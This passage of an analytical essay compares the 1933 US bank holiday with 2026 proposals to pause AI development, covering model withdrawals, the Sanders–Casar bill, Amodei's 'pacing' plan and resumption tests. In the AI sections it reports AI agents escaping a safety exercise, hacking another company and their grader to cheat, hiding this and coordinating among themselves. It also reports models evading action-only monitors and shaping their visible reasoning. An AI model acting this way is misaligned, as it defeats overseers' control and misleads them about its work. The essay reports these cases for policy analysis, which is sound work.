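Three closures cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because several occurred together. New York's closure is also a poor match for the others, since it stopped share trading but did not restrict bank deposits. More cases would help, but governments froze deposits or declared bank holidays in only seven of the 147 banking crises between 1970 and 2012 on a list cited by the Pew Research Center. Those seven are unlikely to be typical, because governments usually close banks only after milder measures have failed. A slow recovery may therefore reflect how bad the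 crisis already was when the banks shut.

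## Where the explanations conflict and what the evidence decides

Other countries' bank closures differed from the American one in too many ways to show why American depositors returned their money to the banks in 1933. We have to use the American evidence to judge whether depositors trusted a guarantee or the licences, whether they had withdrawn their money because they distrusted their banks or the dollar, and whether the banks needed to close at all.

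### A guarantee or a sorting of banks

Silber thinks depositors trusted a blanket guarantee of the reopened banks. Jaremski and colleagues reply that, if so, banks that reopened late should have quickly caught up with those that reopened early, but they did not.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because the guarantee covered only licensed banks. Suppose two equally sound banks each hold 70 in deposits, and each bank's customers have another 30 in cash at home. One bank reopens on 13 March and the other on 5 April. By April the early bank's customers have redeposited their 30, and the late bank's customers have deposited 20 of theirs at the early bank because it was open. They put the last 10 in their own bank when it reopens. The early bank then has 120 and the late one 80.

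From then on the guarantee covers both banks. Depositors have no reason to think the early bank safer, but they also don't need to move the 20 back for safety, so the gap can last for years. If people believed the guarantee, it should stop the late bank from falling further behind once it has a licence, but it need not restore what the bank lost while it was shut.

Depositors also could not count on the March guarantee for the rest of the decade. The formal insurance that began in 1934 was capped, and Wigmore reports that accounts above the cap held $25 billion, two-thirds of the deposits in insured banks. The owners of those accounts had good reason to prefer strong banks in 1940, whatever they had believed in March 1933.

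The late banks may also have been weaker in ways the data don't show. Among national banks, the two groups looked similar in 1929, but by 1932 the banks that would reopen early were already larger and held more cash and capital. Jaremski and colleagues say in a later summary of the study that early banks outgrew "comparable or stronger" banks that reopened only days or weeks later. But they could compare only published balance sheets, which did not show losses on loans.

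A bigger problem is that the balance sheets date from the summers of 1932 and 1933, so the change between them includes the February run. A bank that lost a third of its deposits in February had less cash on 6 March and was less likely to get a licence quickly, so some of the gap may have opened before the holiday began. Leaving out banks that still had no licence in July probably biases the result the other way, because it removes the worst of the late banks.

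Even a perfect comparison of early and late banks would answer only part of the question. In simplified form, the method divides each bank's growth into three parts:

growth = effects common to all banks + effect of reopening early + the bank's own circumstances

Belief in the guarantee would mostly have affected how much money returned to banks overall, as would the radio address and the gold embargo. Jaremski and colleagues estimate the difference between banks that reopened early and those that reopened late, at about 15 percent of assets. Their estimate would be the same if early banks had grown by 5 percent while late ones shrank by 10, or if early banks had grown by 40 percent and late ones by 25. The guarantee could therefore have brought the money back, while the licences determined which banks received it.

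It is well established that banks licensed early ended up with more money, and some depositors probably took the licence date as a sign of how sound a bank was. Nobody has shown how much of the returning cash would have stayed at home if banks had not been sorted this way. Weekly deposits for individual banks, from January to the summer of 1933, could largely settle this. If deposits at late banks grew as fast as at early ones once the late banks had licences, that would support the guarantee explanation. If late banks kept falling behind early banks that had lost the same share of deposits in February, that would support the stigma explanation.

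### A run on the banks or a run on the dollar

Most of the cash had returned to the banks before the dollar began to float in April, so the explanation based on gold policy depends on the embargo and exchange controls of March.

The embargo does explain how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could reopen. Wigmore cites internal memoranda of 6 March estimating that the bank could still issue $9 billion in currency. At the legal ratio, that would have required $3.6 billion in gold, more than the whole Federal Reserve System held, so the estimate presumably assumed that the gold requirement no longer applied. Allan Meltzer, whom Silber cites, says the Federal Reserve Board had suspended it. The New York Reserve Bank could have met a run on the banks with paper money, but it would have needed gold to meet a run on the dollar.

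There is little evidence that the embargo restored trust in the dollar. Foreign-owned gold earmarked in New York hardly fell during March, while Americans, who risked being named on lists of hoarders, returned their gold much faster.

One way to test gold's importance is to look at countries that left the gold standard without closing their banks. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, compared 24 countries and found virtually no serious banking panics in any of them after they left gold. The table converts some of their figures into percentages. A fall means people held fewer deposits for each unit of cash.

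| Country | Left gold | Change in deposits relative to cash that year | Change the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1931 | −7 percent | +11 percent |
| Sweden | September 1931 | 0 percent | −2 percent |
| Norway | September 1931 | −14 percent | −6 percent |
| Canada | October 1931 | −1 percent | +3 percent |
| Finland | October 1931 | −5 percent | +15 percent |
| Greece | April 1932 | −24 percent | −3 percent |
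| United States | March 1933 | −14 percent | +15 percent |

Bernanke and James's list of banking crises includes no bank holiday for the first six countries. In Britain and Finland, deposits still recovered strongly the year after, much as in the United States. This suggests that leaving gold can help calm depositors without a closure.

The international evidence does not show that leaving gold would have ended the American run. Canada's banks had branches across the country, and none failed during the Depression, even while Canada was still on gold. British and Swedish banks spread their risks in a similar way. Bernanke and James also caution that most countries had already taken strong measures to reform their banks by the time they left gold. *The Shoe That Didn't Drop* (Grossman 1994) compared 25 countries and found that both exchange-rate policy and banking structure helped explain which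 ones avoided crises. The United States had thousands of small banks, and most of them were already closed or restricted when Roosevelt stopped gold payments.

Countries that did close their banks are no easier to interpret. Bernanke and James's list mentions bank holidays only in Germany, Hungary and the United States. All three imposed exchange controls in the same month as their bank holidays, so the list has no example of a closure without controls.

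*Still Fettered After All These Years* (Eichengreen 2002) describes a near-consensus among economists that recovery from the Depression came both from leaving gold and from the return of stable banking. That seems right for the United States. The run on the dollar explains why New York's banks closed when they did, but it is unclear how much the embargo encouraged people to deposit notes. Daily records of the notes and gold that households, firms and foreigners each withdrew and returned would show whether they feared the same thing.

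### Whether lending could have kept the banks open

Friedman and Schwartz thought that limits on cash withdrawals in 1930 would have prevented much of the later trouble. The Reserve Banks could also have lent freely to banks facing runs. In *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, Richardson and Troost (2009) tested the effect of such lending in Mississippi, which was split between two Federal Reserve districts.

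The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta served the southern half of the state. During a panic, it rushed cash to the area and lent readily to banks that needed it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis served the northern half and believed that credit should shrink in a recession. Besides the business loans that the law required as collateral, it demanded an equal amount of government bonds, so a bank had to pledge $2 of its most liquid assets to borrow $1.

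The two halves were otherwise much alike, especially near the district border. Both depended on cotton. About nine in ten banks had state charters, and the same state examiners inspected banks in both halves. Most banks did not belong to the Federal Reserve System, but they could borrow from larger banks that did.

In November 1930, Caldwell and Company, a large financial group in Tennessee, collapsed. Over the next three weeks, the Atlanta Reserve Bank increased its loans to member banks in its district by $2.8 million, while loans from the St. Louis Reserve Bank fell by $2.1 million. The panic reached Mississippi on 19 December, after the state closed three banks in one day.

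| Year to 30 June | Suspended, Atlanta half | Suspended, St. Louis half | Liquidated, Atlanta half | Liquidated, St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7.1 percent | 3.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 1931 | 14.2 percent | 39.5 percent | 7.1 percent | 18.6 percent |
| 1932 | 14.9 percent | 11.8 percent | 7.9 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 1933 | 7.5 percent | 7.9 percent | 6.5 percent | 7.9 percent |

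A suspended bank closed its doors for at least a day, and a liquidated bank never reopened. The St. Louis half had far more bank closures only in the year of the panic. The difference largely disappeared after St. Louis adopted a policy more like Atlanta's in July 1931. Of the banks open in July 1929, 73 percent in the Atlanta half and 66 percent in the St. Louis half had not been liquidated by the end of the study.

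Richardson and Troost also estimated how the panic changed a bank's daily risk of failure, counting temporary suspensions as failures. Without Atlanta's lending, they calculate, the panic would have added 2.32 failures a day for every thousand banks. Over the 155 days of the crisis, this adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.36:

2.32 × 155 ÷ 1,000 = 0.36

A cumulative risk of 0.36 means roughly a 30 percent chance of failing. Atlanta's lending reduced the cumulative risk by an estimated 0.31 in its half, and by an estimated 0.28 in counties near the border.

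Many of the banks that closed in the north were probably short of cash rather than insolvent. Examiners had rated assets as good at 37 of the 67 northern banks that suspended during the panic, but at only 3 of the 12 in the south. Closing so many banks also lowered the value of their assets. When officials sold the failed banks' remaining assets, they recovered 99 percent of the estimated value in the south but only 80 percent in the north. The Atlanta Reserve Bank made a profit on its emergency loans.

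In *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, Jalil (2012) extended the comparison along the entire border of the Atlanta district. He found that the lending reduced bank suspensions by 32 to 48 percent, so the result was not limited to Mississippi.

This is strong evidence that more lending in 1930 would have saved many banks, but much weaker evidence about March 1933. Richardson and Troost found no detectable advantage for the Atlanta half in the winter of 1933. By then the two Reserve Banks followed similar policies, so this result does not show that lending had stopped working.

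The Federal Reserve's gold position is a better reason for doubt. Richardson and Troost note that in 1930 the Fed had plenty of gold and was gaining more, so it could lend without endangering the dollar. In March 1933 it was losing gold fast. Bernanke and James note that central banks on the gold standard often tightened credit during a banking panic to protect their reserves. This may be why Grossman found no sign that lenders of last resort made banking systems more stable, even though the Atlanta Fed's lending clearly helped.

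Prompt lending could probably have prevented many of the bank closures of 1930, leaving fewer weak banks in 1933. By 5 March 1933, however, lending alone was not enough, because gold was leaving and the states had already shut most banks. It remains uncertain whether the government had to close every bank or could have combined a gold embargo with limits on cash withdrawals. Records of what each unlicensed bank's assets eventually brought in would help show how many could have survived on loans, though those sums also depended on the later economic recovery.

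### Why the March measures cannot be separated

Roosevelt took all the main measures between 6 and 13 March. Most of them fell between the weekly currency figures for 8 and 15 March, so those figures cannot separate their effects. Daily figures would not help much, because until the first banks reopened people could do little to show renewed trust except return gold or use the special accounts for new deposits. Once banks began to reopen, people were responding to all the measures at once.

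Richardson and Troost could compare two sides of a border because only one side had a Reserve Bank that lent freely. In March 1933, however, the main measures applied to the whole country. Researchers can compare places with more or fewer radios, or banks with earlier or later licences, but these comparisons cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere.

The measures' effects may also have depended on one another. Suppose a guarantee alone would have brought back 10 percent of the hoarded cash, screening alone 10 percent, and the two together 60 percent. Someone who counts the guarantee first would credit it with 10 percentage points and screening with 50, while someone who counts screening first would do the reverse. Both calculations are correct, so even perfect data would not determine a single share of the credit for each measure.

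The cash probably would not have come back by itself once the panic wore off. In Mississippi, withdrawals eased in February 1931, when deposits were 55 percent lower than a year earlier, and deposits stayed near that level until 1934. Bank failures and falling incomes account for some of the missing deposits, but the episode shows that a run can end without the money returning.

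## Halts and pause proposals in AI in 2026

No government has halted AI development across the whole industry, the way Roosevelt halted banking. In June 2026, the US government made one company, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. Members of Congress have since proposed a much wider pause, and the heads of several AI companies have said progress needs to slow down.

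### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI models. It provided for a "voluntary framework" for companies to share these models with the government for review. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress to make the reviews compulsory.

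Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted more than a voluntary scheme. On 10 June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems and should require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models.

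The government used export controls, which let it restrict the technology that Americans supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models entirely, Fortune (2026) reported, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Americans therefore lost access too. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. As in 1933, officials used a law designed mainly for another purpose.

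The reason was fear about security, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Officials seem to have worried that the models could be used for something harmful, probably hacking, since the executive order was about cybersecurity. Later in June they restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after deciding it had similar capabilities.

Some observers doubted this explanation. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were less alarmed by the model than they claimed and were punishing Anthropic for trying to limit how the military could use its Claude models. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this, since the dispute over military use was with Anthropic, not OpenAI. But OpenAI only had to release its model slowly, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released.

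It is unclear what officials checked before they let the models return. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already called the administration's case-by-case interventions in the industry a "shadow AI policy". Fortune wrote at the end of July that the administration was restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An AI company could guess from the two cases that strong hacking abilities would cause trouble, but not how strong they had to be or what safeguards would satisfy the government.

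The June order was also much narrower than a development pause. It covered who could use two finished models, not whether Anthropic or anyone else could train new ones.

### Requests that companies hold back

The government has sometimes obtained restrictions on AI releases without a formal order. According to the risk analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think this process should become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to reach a wider release.

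The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic in December to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. These measures might meet part of the agency's concern because they limit who can use what the companies already know, but they do not stop the companies from finding more.

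### The OpenAI agent incident

Much of the pressure for a wider pause came from an incident at OpenAI that became public in July. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped their restricted environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

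The agents coordinated through a shared message board, where they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. One message read, "We should obey collective." The office chose this and two other messages while promoting a ban, so they are weak evidence of what the rest were like.

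Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a similar account and cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He adds that the agents tried to hack the system grading their work and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. He also writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, which seems to conflict with Axios's statement that they were looking for answers. Both could be right if the agents attacked several targets, or if Amodei meant only that the assignment didn't call for attacking another company.

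Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that agents become much better at hacking while companies become no better at controlling them. The second assumption is harder to accept than the first, because an incident like this gives every AI company a strong reason to improve its controls.

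Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI systems got out of control and hacked other companies, according to Sanders's office. Amodei describes the other cases as less severe than the OpenAI incident.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders had already proposed a less direct measure in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would have slowed the growth of computing power but left companies free to train new models in existing data centres.

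They had not released the full text of the September bill when they announced it. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out these terms:

| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence |
| Temporary pause | Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
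| The agency's powers | It would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals; a "corporate death penalty" for organisations |
| Other countries | The United States would seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls |

The prison term is twice the maximum that Roosevelt threatened in his first bank proclamation. The "corporate death penalty" presumably means dissolving the company.

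Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than most people, who use the word for AI far more capable than any human. Their proposed definition includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Some models already on sale arguably meet the first part, since they match or beat most people at mathematics, programming and many kinds of office work. If a court agreed, the permanent ban would apply to existing products, and the temporary pause would matter much less. The sponsors may not have intended this, because the announcement from Sanders's office uses a higher standard, systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary also does not define "advanced AI development", although companies would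 need to know whether it covered, for example, small improvements to an existing model.

The pause would end when the agency was ready, not on a fixed date, which avoids restarting development before any rules exist. But it could last for years if Congress underfunded the agency, or if a president who disliked its purpose was slow to appoint its head. An opponent of AI could keep the pause going by delaying the rules.

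Sanders and Casar say they are holding the companies to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. That judgement is harsh, but the companies wrote the promises so that each could decide for itself whether the conditions for stopping had been met.

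Calls to slow AI down have come from different political camps. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, appeared with Sanders at a Washington event in mid-September and also called for stronger control of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the following day.

Bannon wanted the President to act alone because he thought Congress would take too long to pass a law, but the legal objection in Just Security would apply here too. Export controls were enough to remove two models from the market. It is much less clear that they could stop an American company from training a model in America for its own use.

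Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. When the two presidents met later in September, the White House agreed on a more modest step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei's September essay proposes "pacing", in which companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The essay is often cited in support of a pause, but he writes that pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

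His two reasons for slowing down now are the OpenAI incident and AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer. He attributes that progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and thinks this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed the same concern a few days earlier and called for "extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

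The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

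Amodei borrows the first step from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. It is the easiest of the three steps for a company to take alone, because it takes little time unless the evaluators find a problem.

Amodei also explains why he changed his mind. In 2023 more than a thousand scientists and business leaders asked AI companies to pause for at least six months. He thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries researchers, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

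This is a good argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, but if researchers learn most from the most capable models, they will always have some reason to build the next one before they stop. Amodei needs to say at what level of capability the danger outweighs what there is to learn. His answer in November was to propose a legal speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits.

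Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, and Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still far from adequate, which would mean that other companies are copying Anthropic's speed without gaining enough safety.

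### Why no company wants to stop alone

Several AI leaders have said they would slow down or pause, usually provided that others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, collects three of the earlier statements in this table.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | Would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could |
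| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials |

The July statement comes from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition whose wording OpenAI helped shape. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

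In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two AI companies are equally advanced, and these numbers combine each company's gains in profit and safety, with Company A's result first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

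Now suppose each company promises to pause for as long as the other does, and inspectors have a probability p of catching a secret training run. If they catch a cheat, the other company resumes work and both get 1. The expected result of cheating is then:

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is below 3 whenever p is greater than one third, so even mediocre inspectors could sustain the agreement. But inspections have to be better when companies value the lead more. If getting ahead alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch a cheat more than 78 percent of the time.

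Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted in a Lawfare article. But it also warned that verification would be hard. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it said, as quoted by Olson and Schechner in The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic added that whoever continued while others paused might take the lead.

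American competition law is a further obstacle. Companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. The Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a joint pause. Amodei similarly writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A pause imposed by Congress would largely avoid this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

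### The case against a pause

The Trump administration has rejected the calls to slow down. The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster* described the split in mid-September. On 29 September Trump met technology leaders at the White House, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

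The main argument against a pause is competition with China. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep working at the same speed, a six-month pause by American companies alone would cut their lead to two months, and a one-year pause would put them four months behind. RANE warned in June that even the government's limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their own models abroad.

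Amodei accepts much of this. He opposes a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as stricter controls on advanced chips. Sanders's answer is a treaty binding both countries. The competition argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a short delay or a joint pause that each side could verify.

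A pause would also delay the good AI can do. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of even a one-year delay. Supporters of a pause have to argue that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by enough to justify those deaths, though nobody can measure the deaths or the reduction in risk with much confidence.

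Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The worry is reasonable, because during a pause the company with the best model could keep selling it while nobody else was allowed to build a better one. New companies would lose the most, because they would have no advanced model to sell.

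In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow the race. Karpf still agrees with Amodei that a race driven by profit is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. OpenAI took a similar position in June, when it said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Karpf's objection is a reason to keep AI companies from designing the pause, and it applies at least as strongly to the September accord, under which they would largely supervise themselves.

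## What an AI development pause could take from 1933

Each of the 2026 halts covered a few models or a single line of research. The table compares nine features of the 1933 bank holiday with what an industry-wide halt would need.

| Feature in 1933 | Nearest counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: state closures and New York's loss of gold | A serious incident, such as AI agents escaping a test | Partly, because companies may notice late |
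| Every bank closed at once | A stop to all large training runs | Within one country; elsewhere only by agreement |
| An order and much of a bill drafted beforehand | A halt law that Congress passes in advance | Yes |
| Exceptions for food, wages and other essentials | Existing services, security fixes and safety research | Mostly, though safety research is hard to define |
| Work during the closure: sorting banks and supplying cash | Investigating the incident, repairing controls and testing models | Yes, but it takes longer |
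| A licence for each sound bank | A licence for each developer that passes an outside examination | Poorly, because nobody agrees on the measure |
| Reopening over three days, by location | Restarting the least risky work first | Yes |
| Roosevelt's radio address | A public account of what went wrong and what happens next | Yes, but it cannot reduce the danger |
| No end date after 9 March | Licences for individual developers, and an expiry date for the government's powers | Yes |

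### Starting a halt

In 1933 officials could follow the crisis through regular figures on gold and currency. AI has no comparable figures, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had hacked another company. A halt that depends on companies reporting their own accidents could therefore start late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators working inside AI companies have clear ways to escalate what they find, which would make a late start less likely.

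The trigger also has to be rare. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. Anthropic and Meta had incidents too. A law that stopped the industry whenever an agent left its test would have stopped it several times that year. It would make more sense to require serious damage, or signs that several companies' models could do the same thing.

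An AI halt should begin everywhere at once and without warning, as Roosevelt's bank holiday did. Stopping developers one at a time would let the others pull ahead, and giving them notice would let them rush to finish a large training run. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they would lose little work by stopping overnight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the American companies that signed September's White House accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A halt could start with these companies, but it would have to cover smaller ones as well, or staff and money would move to them.

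Roosevelt's lawyers had to rely on a wartime statute, and in June 2026 the government used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models. Congress could pass a law in advance for halting AI development, which would apply only after a defined emergency and lapse after a few years unless renewed. Preparing the law in advance is probably the easiest of the 1933 measures to copy, and it would do very little harm if the emergency never came.

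### What would keep running

Roosevelt banned almost all banking and let the Treasury write exceptions during the week. An AI halt could be narrower from the start, because people can keep using existing models while developers stop training new ones. If an existing model had caused the emergency, its use would have to stop too. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, governments would have to monitor their use as well as their training.

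Security fixes and safety research are harder to exempt. Repairing a flaw in a model can mean training it a little more, and some safety research also makes models more capable. The Treasury had similar trouble telling wage payments from hoarding, and ruled on doubtful cases one at a time. An AI pause could allow any experiment below a set amount of computation and have an official review larger ones. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a limit would not stop progress completely, because developers could still improve their data and methods.

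### What a developer would have to show before resuming

Bank examiners in 1933 made mistakes, but they had years of files on most national banks, and everyone agreed that solvency was the right measure.

Outside examination of AI companies is much newer than bank examination. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest thing yet to a common examination. For a month, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies. All four took part voluntarily, whereas banks in 1933 needed a licence to reopen.

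Since the autumn, evaluators have also begun working inside two companies. Anthropic promised them permanent access in September, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). In October, it gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's post, *An update on independent evaluators*, says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

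OpenAI signed more limited agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, and the Apollo and Transluce pilots are too short to provide that.

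Working inside a company lets evaluators see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the OpenAI agent incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this claim because it does such work, but the argument is sound. The agents escaped during an exercise inside OpenAI, where the company's own controls mattered as much as the model. Apollo also warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

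In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo has also proposed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before continuing. These could serve as a resumption test. "Subversion" here means an AI model trying to defeat the methods its developers use to control it or its successors.

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
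3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims are specific enough for an outsider to look for evidence against them. They do not cover criminals using an obedient model to build a weapon, so a full test would need to cover more. The third claim is very strict, since a single attempt would disqualify a model, however harmless the result.

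The fourth claim is becoming harder to support. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In 1933 an examiner could improve on an outdated report by visiting the bank again, but examining next year's AI model might reveal less than examining this year's.

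Developers' own safety frameworks do not fill the gap. They set conditions a model must meet before release, but Finke notes that these conditions are necessary, while a resumption test needs sufficient ones. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a model that passes that check could still be dangerous in other ways. Outsiders can still test the reasoning behind such decisions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

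Finke also grades possible conditions for easing an international limit on AI. The accuracy grade reflects how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set period has passed | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it ends |
| No AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Calm under the limits says little about what would happen without them |
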